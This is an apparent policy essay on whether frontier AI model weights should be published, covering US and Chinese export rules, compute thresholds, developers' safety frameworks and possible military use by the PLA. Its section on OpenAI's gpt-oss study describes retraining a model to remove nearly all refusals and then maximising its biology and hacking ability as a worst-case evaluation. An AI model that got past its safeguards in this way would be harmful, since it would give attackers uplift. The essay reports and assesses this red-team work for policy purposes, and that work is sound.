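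The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases, so GLM-5.3 and K3 would stay available. It is less clear how the rules would treat the first publication of a new model. The ministry promised simplified licensing for open-source exports, which implies that some releases would need a licence. If so, officials could approve harmless models quickly and refuse the strongest ones. This would resemble the tiered system that Cheung and Wang described in August, in which basic models are released freely, frontier models undergo a security review and the most sensitive models are limited to domestic use. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (October 2026), Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS interpreted the draft as a possible shift away from Beijing's long support for open weights. The ministries had not issued final rules by 22 October, and the consultation ran until 15 November.

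### If secrecy helps the PLA, why publish?

A published Chinese model is as available to the armed forces of the United States, Taiwan and India as it is to the PLA. A government that expected its military to gain most from secrecy would take a copy for the PLA and make the developer keep the weights private. Beijing has the legal power to demand a copy of the weights, but it let Moonshot and Zhipu publish them.

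Beijing may have had little to hide from its main rival. The US military can already use better American models, so in the working formula its gain from GLM-5.3 is zero, apart from the convenience of running a capable model offline. Taiwan and India gain more, but both can probably buy closed American models for much of the same work. Keeping GLM-5.3 secret would therefore have lost Chinese companies customers abroad while depriving the Pentagon of almost nothing. The calculation would reverse if a Chinese model overtook the American ones, because publishing it would then give the US military a better model than it already had.

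Secrecy has an extra value in hacking that general capability scores don't measure, because an intelligence service can use an unknown software flaw only until someone else finds and repairs it. Suppose others have a 5 per cent chance of doing so each month, so a flaw lasts 20 months on average. If publishing a strong model doubled that chance, the average would fall to 10 months and the service's stock of flaws would lose half its value. But American defenders had been searching for flaws with Mythos Preview, a model at least as good as GLM-5.3, since the spring, so withholding GLM-5.3 would have protected few Chinese secrets from them.

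Beijing may also expect the PLA's advantage to come from what it adds to a model. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the October draft would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence. Under the draft, a company could publish a general model while a version trained on PLA data stayed secret. The PLA's tenders for cyber ranges fit this approach, since a foreign army can't download its practice networks or records of past operations.

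Beijing may instead not have decided yet, as Webster believes. K3's weights were due less than three weeks after the Commerce Ministry's talks became public, and GLM-5.3's followed about a month later, while the ministry was still consulting. Permission given during a policy review is weak evidence that officials had weighed and accepted the military consequences. Outsiders also wouldn't know if the PLA already had something better than the published model.

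These explanations lead to different expectations. If Beijing tolerates publication because China is behind, it should become stricter as Chinese models approach the American frontier, and they are close in hacking ability. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego, quoted by Shen (2026), similarly said that China might come to find such models too dangerous to release. If Beijing instead let a company publish a model clearly better at hacking than any American model, it could hardly expect much military value from keeping it secret.

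A decision to close the models would be harder to interpret. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* notes that by April some Chinese laboratories had begun keeping their newest weights private, and cites an argument that they cannot keep giving away models that are so expensive to train. A Chinese company that stopped publishing weights might be obeying the Commerce Ministry, protecting the PLA's advantage or trying to make money from its models.

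## United States rules on model weights: why published models were left out

Beijing's October draft would exempt technology that is already public from export controls, as American law has long done. In January 2025 the US government applied that principle to the strongest AI models, controlling the export of closed weights but not published ones. A developer would have needed permission to send a powerful model's weights to one foreign company, but not to publish them where any foreign military could download them.

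### The AI diffusion rule

The United States left published models out of its export controls in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports of dual-use goods and technology, issued the rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created the first US export control on model weights. BIS justified this control partly on military grounds, citing a US intelligence assessment that AI models could enable advanced military and intelligence applications and support powerful hacking operations.

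The control covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations), including any later fine-tuning. Sending their weights to any other country would have required a licence. BIS would normally have approved exports to 17 allies and refused the rest, according to *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The control also covered weights produced abroad on American chips. Winter-Levy (2025) pointed out in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* that no existing model met the threshold when the rule came out, but BIS expected some to reach it soon.

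BIS excluded every model with published weights from the rule. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says the rule "does not in any way inhibit the publication" of open weights. BIS (2025) also exempted "intentional publication" in the security conditions for overseas data centres, but this exemption does not cover theft or leaks by employees.

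A company could also export a closed model made by further training a published one, as long as the additional training stayed within a limit. Law firms disagree about the limit. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) puts it at 10²⁵ additional operations or 10 per cent of the training operations, whichever is higher, while ArentFox Schiff gives 2.5 × 10²⁵ or 25 per cent. On either reading, most fine-tuned versions of open models would have stayed outside the control.

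Under these rules, an American laboratory would have needed a licence to send controlled weights to a company in India, and BIS would normally have refused it. But the laboratory could have posted the same weights online without a licence, and both the Indian company and the PLA could have downloaded them.

### A threshold tied to the largest open model

BIS also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the largest published model. If *C* is the number of operations used to train a closed model and *C*ₒ is the number used for the largest published one, the control applied only when:

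*C* ≥ 10²⁶ and *C* ≥ *C*ₒ

If a developer had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the effective threshold for closed models would have risen to that level. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, BIS reasoned that someone who wanted to threaten American security would have no reason to obtain a closed model weaker than one already online. The forum LessWrong rejected this essay for relying on a language model, so its quotations from BIS deserve some caution, but the reasoning fits the exemption that both law firms describe.

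This is close to comparing a model with the best alternative model, but BIS applied the comparison to exports of closed weights, not to publication. A company could have published a model far better than anything the PLA had, and the rule's only effect would have been to free more closed models for export. The comparison was also based on training compute rather than ability, so a large but badly trained open model could have freed much better closed models from control.

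*The Open-Weight Paradox* quotes BIS as concluding that the economic and social benefits of publication "currently outweigh the risks". The evidence on benefits was fairly thin. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found few studies of the economic effect of advanced open-weight models, so it used estimates that open science in general is worth €65–95 billion a year to the European Union's economy. BIS's judgement of the military risk was reasonable in January 2025, when the American lead over China was small. By SCSP's figures, the lead had tripled by November, but the exemption, had it still been in force, would have covered published models just as before.

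### Published information in export law

The exemption for published material was much older than the rule on model weights. Under section 734.7 of the export regulations, technology and software count as "published" once they are available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination, and BIS then generally has no authority over them. The exemption covers textbooks, journals, conference papers and websites. It protects open research, which a 1985 presidential directive said should stay unrestricted unless the government classified it. It also reflects a practical limit, since export controls cannot stop a foreign military from reading what is already public.

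WilmerHale notes that whether a model counts as published depends on its licence. The case for treating Meta's first LLaMA as published would have been weaker than for DeepSeek's R1, because Meta gave LLaMA to selected researchers case by case, while anyone may copy and pass on R1. A developer that tried to limit redistribution for safety reasons could therefore have faced export controls that a less careful developer avoided.

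The principle has exceptions. BIS keeps some control over published encryption software, and since 2020 it has controlled files posted online that a 3D printer can use directly to make a gun. It could in theory add another for weights above some level of capability, but developers would probably challenge that as a violation of the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

People who argue that the First Amendment protects published model weights find their best precedents in encryption cases. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, and held that requiring him to get a licence first was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the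 First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* overstates the case when it says that courts have consistently applied the strictest constitutional test to restrictions on code. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. Weights may be even harder to defend as speech. Unlike source code, they are billions of numbers that an automated process produced, and nobody can read an argument in them. Henderson and Lemley doubt, for similar reasons, that copyright covers weights. However, researchers study weights to learn how models work, and American courts are most suspicious of rules that require permission before publishing. A narrow rule based on a model's tested hacking ability would be more likely to survive in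 court than a general licence requirement for large open models, but no court has ruled on either.

### From monitoring to promotion

In July 2024, six months before the rule, another part of the Commerce Department, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), had advised against restricting open models for the time being. It concluded that the evidence was not strong enough either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. In its *Recommendations*, NTIA asked the government to collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act.

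NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* suggested watching the best closed models for early warning, because open models would probably show similar abilities within months or years. This was good advice, since Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability appeared in an open model, GLM-5.3, about four months later. But a warning is useful only if the government can act on it before the weights are published, and NTIA's advice gave it no power to do so.

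The diffusion rule did not last long enough to affect any release. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The new Trump administration objected to the burden on American companies and to the way the rule sorted friendly countries into tiers. These objections had little to do with open weights, but BIS dropped the control on closed weights along with the rest of the rule.

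The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 then made it policy to support open models. It left the decision to publish with the developer but said that the government should create a supportive environment. It argued that open models help start-ups, researchers and organisations whose data is too sensitive to send to a supplier, and that they have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards. Open models do help organisations with sensitive data, including the PLA as well as American banks, because they can use the models without sending that data to a supplier.

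The government became more cautious about closed models in 2026. An executive order of 3 June called for a framework for testing frontier models before release. At a meeting with AI companies on 4 August, officials presented a voluntary system that left out open models, although they were considering adding them (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). The exemption is hard to justify on security grounds, because a review before release is the last chance to prevent misuse of an open model.

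### What a compute threshold misses

A legal threshold based on computing has clear attractions. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and a regulator does not have to agree on which tests matter. For an ordinary language model, a common approximation is:

training operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

The factor of six accounts for the pass through the model that predicts each token and the larger calculation that then adjusts the weights. The table applies the formula to three open models, including the American model used to build ChatBIT and the Chinese model DeepSeek used to build R1.

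| Model | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 7.8 × 10²² | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38% |

Even if BIS had applied its training-compute threshold to open models, none of these models would have reached it. The DeepSeek model that PLA units requested was built on a base model trained with about a thirtieth of that compute.

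A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would now miss some frontier models too. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used less than that (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The figure includes training after the initial stage, according to *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong (backslashN, 2026). A commenter there noted that "most" may not include the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, and guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5. If so, the threshold would still cover the very strongest models but miss others close behind them.

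Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, concluded that a 10²⁶ threshold alone is inadequate. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic accepted that figure as a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's frontier AI law, but has proposed 10²⁵ since June. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible, though outsiders cannot check the comparison because laboratories keep their training figures secret.

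A threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cover Llama 3.1 405B but miss DeepSeek-V3 by a factor of three. It would also weaken over time. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in January 2025 could be matched with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later, and with less than the threshold soon afterwards. The diffusion rule allowed its threshold to rise as open models grew, but not to fall as training became more efficient.

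Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the initial stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed limits based partly on loss, and Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in reply. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects better methods, but it is measured before the later training that teaches a model to write code or solve problems. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, so they would have roughly the same pretraining loss, although GLM-5.3 is far better at hacking.

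Counting operations loses most of its main advantage when the decision is whether to publish a model, because the model already exists and the developer or a government laboratory can test what it does. A low compute threshold could still determine which models need testing, as long as models below it were not automatically treated as safe to publish.

### Congress wants an American alternative

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, and that the United States had no competitive open alternative at the price and performance customers wanted. The committees want first to build one, and also to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and make it easier to trace which models American products contain. The Select Committee on the CCP's *China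 is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) presents the first aim as sparing companies a choice between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones.

The same committees published evidence that the PLA seeks open models, and the PLA could also download an American one. But an open American model with a two-point lead over the best Chinese one would give the PLA under 2 point-months, compared with about 11 for Claude Fable 5 under the same assumptions. The committees could therefore achieve most of their commercial aims with a cheap, well-supported American model at roughly the Chinese level, without asking any company to publish its best model.

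Members of Congress have also made three proposals on frontier AI, none of which was law by early December. Each would let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's article *The strongest AI bills yet*, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. Whether these powers would stop a developer from publishing weights will depend on how the final texts define a release. If Congress copied the diffusion rule's exemption for published models, the power to block a model would do little to keep it from a foreign army.

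### Would restraint cede the field to China?

Opponents of restrictions argue that if American companies hold back, users will turn to Chinese suppliers. Winter-Levy describes an early version of this argument from 2025, when Nvidia and Oracle fought the diffusion rule's limits on chip exports. Both wanted to sell more hardware, but they also had a strategic point, since a country that could not buy American chips might buy from Huawei. Biden officials replied that China could not yet make enough advanced chips for itself, let alone for export.

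That reply does not work for weights, because copying a file costs almost nothing and Chinese laboratories already offer their weights worldwide. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* found that Chinese open models appeared to be pulling ahead of American ones in use and adaptation, though nobody has complete figures. The House committees' chairmen fear a repeat of what happened with Huawei's telecommunications equipment. A congressional committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

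This argument supports publishing competitive American models, but it is much weaker for publishing the strongest ones. According to Stanford HAI, users chose DeepSeek's V3 and R1 because the models were free, adaptable, cheap to run and good enough for many jobs, even though they were not the best at everything. An American company could compete for the same users with a model weaker than its best. Withholding a model no better than Kimi K3 would lose customers without denying the PLA anything, so the military case for restraint applies only to models well ahead of Kimi K3.

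Publishing the strongest models could also shrink the lead the policy is meant to protect. CSET warns that open models may help adversaries keep pace with the United States in some areas of AI research. Chinese developers had already learned from LLaMA's design, and they could freely study and distil the strongest models if those were published too.

Finally, American restraint might not remain one-sided. If Beijing adopts its October draft and refuses licences for its strongest models, foreign customers could no longer download them, and American companies would lose fewer customers by keeping their own best weights closed. The PLA could still get the Chinese models privately. If Beijing goes on allowing publication, American developers will face stronger commercial pressure to release better models, but with each Chinese release, an American model will have to be more capable to add anything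 to what the PLA already has.

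## OpenAI's gpt-oss: a release threshold tested before publication

American export law lets developers decide whether to publish weights, so each company sets its own release threshold, the level of capability or risk above which it keeps weights private. OpenAI applied one in August 2025, when it published gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, its researchers trained the larger model for misuse to find out how dangerous it could become. They tested it on biological weapons and hacking, but not on the intelligence, targeting and planning work that appears throughout the PLA's tenders.

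### Training a model for misuse

Developers of earlier open models had mostly estimated the danger by counting how often a model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that this tests only the version the developer releases. Anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model, so they wanted to estimate how dangerous a capable attacker could make it.

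The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without reducing its general ability. They then used OpenAI's best training methods to make one version as good as possible at biology and another at hacking. The biology version practised specialist problems with a web browser. The hacking version practised on 264 puzzles in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI did not release either version. The researchers left out a third danger that OpenAI tracks, AI that improves itself, because the model was not close to the level of concern.

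OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses two questions. The first is whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity. In biology, High means the model can give novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. The second question is whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

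### Close to o3 in biology, weak at hacking

The researchers compared the retrained versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. In biology, they also compared them with three Chinese open models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. SecureBio, a non-profit, helped run four further biology tests.

| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Against Chinese open models |
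|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Long questions about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| SecureBio's tests, on average | About level | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek |
| Professional hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
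| Five simulated networks, without hints | Both 0% | Not compared |

The biology results probably overstate what gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not retrain the Chinese models as an attacker could. When they tested the ordinary gpt-oss without browsing, another open model already scored at or near its level on most tests.

The extra hacking training improved the model's score on professional puzzles by less than the margin of error, and none of the other methods the researchers tried added more than four percentage points. The model wasted time, mishandled its tools and abandoned promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75 per cent of them. Military hackers search public code for flaws on their own machines, and they also work on live networks, where they try to stay hidden. The researchers thought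 a well-resourced attacker might accept that many attempts when searching code, but probably not on a live network.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, concluded that the retrained model had not reached High in either field, and the company published the weights. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add slightly to the biological ability of open models. They all worked for OpenAI, which had an interest in this conclusion, but SecureBio's tests broadly support it. OpenAI was already treating its closed product ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. It would have struggled to justify publishing that model's weights, since an attacker could have trained the safeguards away.

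### An attacker poorer than a state

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with good engineers, strong training software, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the ability to build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. These assumptions overstate the resources of a typical PLA contractor, since the AI contracts that CSET counted averaged about $256,000. But they don't fit the Chinese state, which can call on laboratories that already train better models than gpt-oss.

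A state also has data that OpenAI's researchers lacked. Their hacking puzzles included no previously unknown flaws in real software, but a military hacking unit may have a private stock of such flaws and records of past operations. An army can keep improving a downloaded model for years after the developer has finished testing it.

These differences matter little for gpt-oss-120b, which scored almost six points below the best Chinese open model on Epoch AI's index. A state that already has a better model has little reason to spend money improving gpt-oss-120b. The differences would matter for a model ahead of the state's best alternative, because later training can achieve much more than it did in OpenAI's test, as GLM-5.3 showed. Zhipu may have had a better base model than OpenAI's researchers did, or used better methods a year later. Either way, a test before release measures only what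 the testers can get out of a model at the time.

The definition of High in biology also fits states badly, because it is based on help to novices and state weapons programmes employ specialists. A model could help novices a great deal and add nothing to such a programme, or it could be useless to novices but save the specialists months of work.

OpenAI's researchers focused on the larger model because it was more capable, but EdgeRunner chose the smaller one for its military assistant because it fits on a laptop. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that ease of use could affect risk in ways their scores do not measure, and ease of use may be the model's main appeal for soldiers without a network connection.

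The safeguards built into gpt-oss would hardly slow a state down. OpenAI's researchers removed the refusals with a modest amount of extra training, and an army with competent engineers could do the same. OpenAI had also cut some biology material from the initial training data by about half, but the researchers found no substantial effect on biological ability when they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this cut. Filtering would do even less to limit military planning, which draws on the same geography, languages and logistics as civilian work.

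### Which users developers have in mind

OpenAI (2026) still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The other leading American laboratories have comparable documents: Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Although these documents do not exclude states as potential misusers of a model, none treats ordinary military work as a harm.

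| Developer | Users the thresholds concern | Are states excluded? | Do intelligence analysis, targeting and planning count as harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Novices in biology; mainly advanced attackers in hacking | Not expressly | No |
| Meta | Low-skill and high-skill groups | No, Meta expressly considers them | No; attacks with drone swarms are an "emerging" risk |
| Anthropic | People with basic technical training, well-funded teams and, for automated research, teams backed by leading states | No | No, although Anthropic mentions weapons development |
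| Google DeepMind | "Threat actors" in general | Not expressly | No, although large-scale manipulation counts |

Meta's criteria explain why ordinary military work is missing. A risk must be plausible, catastrophic and impossible to bring about without general-purpose AI, and its effects must be immediate or irreversible. An army could gain a great deal from using a model to read intercepted messages for ten years, without that use meeting these conditions. Meta gives the example of someone using commercial drone swarms to kill people, but considers its methods for testing this risk too immature to set a threshold.

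Anthropic's thresholds come closest to addressing military power directly. One covers AI that could automate the work of large research teams in fields that affect the global balance of power, including weapons development, though for now the company tests only for automated AI research. Anthropic recommends that all developers whose models reach this broader threshold make a strong case that even users backed by "top-tier states" will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but it does not promise to follow this recommendation alone. Because Anthropic keeps its weights closed, its concern about states is that they will steal the weights.

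Google DeepMind leaves more to its own discretion. It recommends a level of security for the weights of a model that reaches a dangerous capability, but it can accept a lower level if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

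In April 2026, Meta changed its rule for high-risk models from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations". The new rule is looser for closed models. One example of what Meta would accept in biology is a model that responds safely to 80 per cent of dangerous requests, and to 40 per cent when users try to trick it. For published weights, however, Meta also considers attackers who can retrain the model, and OpenAI's experiment suggests that such attackers can remove almost all refusals. If Meta applies its rule strictly, it should therefore still keep high-risk models closed until there are safeguards that survive retraining.

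Chinese developers have published less about their thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such policies, none of them Chinese. The list predates the 2026 versions of the American documents, so a Chinese company may have published a policy since. Zhipu delayed publishing GLM-5.3 by two weeks as a precaution, but outsiders can't infer from the delay what test result would make the company withhold its next model.

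### Which American developers publish their best models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the weights of their strongest models. Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models, and among the large American laboratories, Meta has come closest to publishing its best work. Meta kept the first Muse Spark closed, but Fortune (2026) reported in August that it planned to publish Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* later reported that Meta had not decided whether to publish version 1.3. The New York Times' *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, would not say whether a more powerful model in development would be open. Meta appears to decide model by model, and may publish a model only when it has a stronger one to sell.

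### Should ordinary military use count as harm?

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that developers and governments have concentrated on the wrong military danger. Policy on AI misuse has centred on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a use the paper considers largely hypothetical, while armed forces already use AI for intelligence, surveillance and selecting targets. Its main examples are Israeli systems used in Gaza, including Lavender, which it says relied on error-prone processing of personal data and contributed to many civilian deaths. These systems are not general-purpose models, but the paper says companies are now bringing such models into the same kind of work.

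Khlaaf and colleagues see personal data as the link between commercial models and military use. Developers train commercial models on large amounts of personal data, and an army could use what the models learned to identify or track people. They therefore want developers to remove personal data from training sets, and think governments may need to keep military systems separate from commercial models. They do not think withholding weights would help, because attackers can use a paid service to extract a model's training data and copy its behaviour.

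Their criticism of the thresholds is sound, because a model could pass every test in OpenAI's study and still be very good at combining reports into a list of targets. Their proposed remedy, a model without personal data, is weaker. Such a model would contain less information about particular people, but an integrator can connect it to police files, intercepted messages or the open internet. They also underestimate how much protection closed weights give, since copying a model through paid access is slow and only partial.

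One reply is that nobody can keep general-purpose software from a state. In a 2024 letter quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering, Zuckerberg argued that America's adversaries are good at espionage and can easily steal a model that fits on a thumb drive. If so, keeping all models closed would mainly deprive universities and small companies. He later added that delaying American releases by even a month could let foreign models get ahead (Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026)). Zuckerberg's company benefits from open release, but he is right that an army can already download a capable model.

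The argument fails for a model well ahead of what the PLA has, because theft might fail but publication would certainly give it the weights. If the PLA had an even chance of stealing Claude Fable 5, publishing the model would still have given it about half of the 11 point-months in the earlier example.

Another reply is that military use is outside a safety developer's responsibility. Armies analyse intelligence and plan operations lawfully, and a Ukrainian officer defending a city needs many of the same abilities as a Russian officer attacking it, so no test of a model could separate the two uses. A threshold that counted all useful planning as harm would rule out releasing nearly every capable model, and elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide which armies to help.

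This is a good reason to leave ordinary military work out of a test for catastrophic misuse, but a less convincing one for ignoring that work when deciding whether to publish. Once a model is published, nobody can refuse it to an army, so the release decision is the last chance for a developer or government to consider which armies will benefit.

### How a relative threshold can rise

OpenAI's second question, whether gpt-oss went far beyond existing open models, is a test of marginal risk. Such a test stops a developer from withholding a model that would change nothing, but the standard moves with every release. Suppose developers regard a lead of *d* points over the best open model as too small to matter. If that model scores *L*, then after *n* releases the best open model could score:

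*L* + *nd*

If each release is allowed to raise the level by 3 points, five releases could raise it by 15, about a year's progress at the frontier, without any developer breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small increases could bring open models to a dangerous level, and they advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

Judging each release separately can also understate how much an army gains. In the working formula, the gain grows with the square of the lead, so five separate leads of 3 points count as 5 × 3² = 45. But if the releases come so quickly that the army's own alternative has hardly improved, the army ends up 15 points ahead of where it would have been, which counts as 15² = 225, or five times as much.

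Open models have become much better at hacking. In August 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete an attack on any of OpenAI's five simulated networks without hints. Eleven months later, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a different simulated network in one of ten attempts.

A fixed ceiling would not move when a rival published something better. Meta has one as the first stage of its hacking tests. If a model solves at least 75 per cent of any category of simple puzzles within ten attempts each, Meta provisionally rates it high-risk and tests it on harder problems. Where each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, the line falls at:

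1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.75, so *p* ≈ 13%

At the next stage, Meta would rate a model high-risk if, for example, it completed an attack on a realistic company network at least once in ten attempts without setting off an alarm. K3's single success does not show whether it would meet this threshold, because its testers did not penalise alarms. K3's rating would not depend on how well GLM or DeepSeek had done.

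Anthropic also uses a fixed baseline in one case. To judge whether a model can replace scarce weapons specialists, it compares the model's effect with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Other developers' standards can change with what their rivals release. Google DeepMind considers the risk of a deployment likely to be low if similarly capable models are already available with few safeguards. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection (AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*).

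Anthropic moved in the same direction in February 2026. It had previously promised to keep the absolute risk of its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company reasoned that if it slowed down alone, less careful developers would take the lead. Anthropic still promises to disclose when it considers the absolute risk significant, and its board and an independent trust must approve any decision that depends heavily on comparison with competitors.

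A fixed ceiling is weak because it binds only the developers who accept it. If a Chinese laboratory publishes a model above an American company's ceiling, the company can no longer keep that level of ability from the PLA by withholding a similar model. The ceiling therefore does the most good before any developer has published a model above it.
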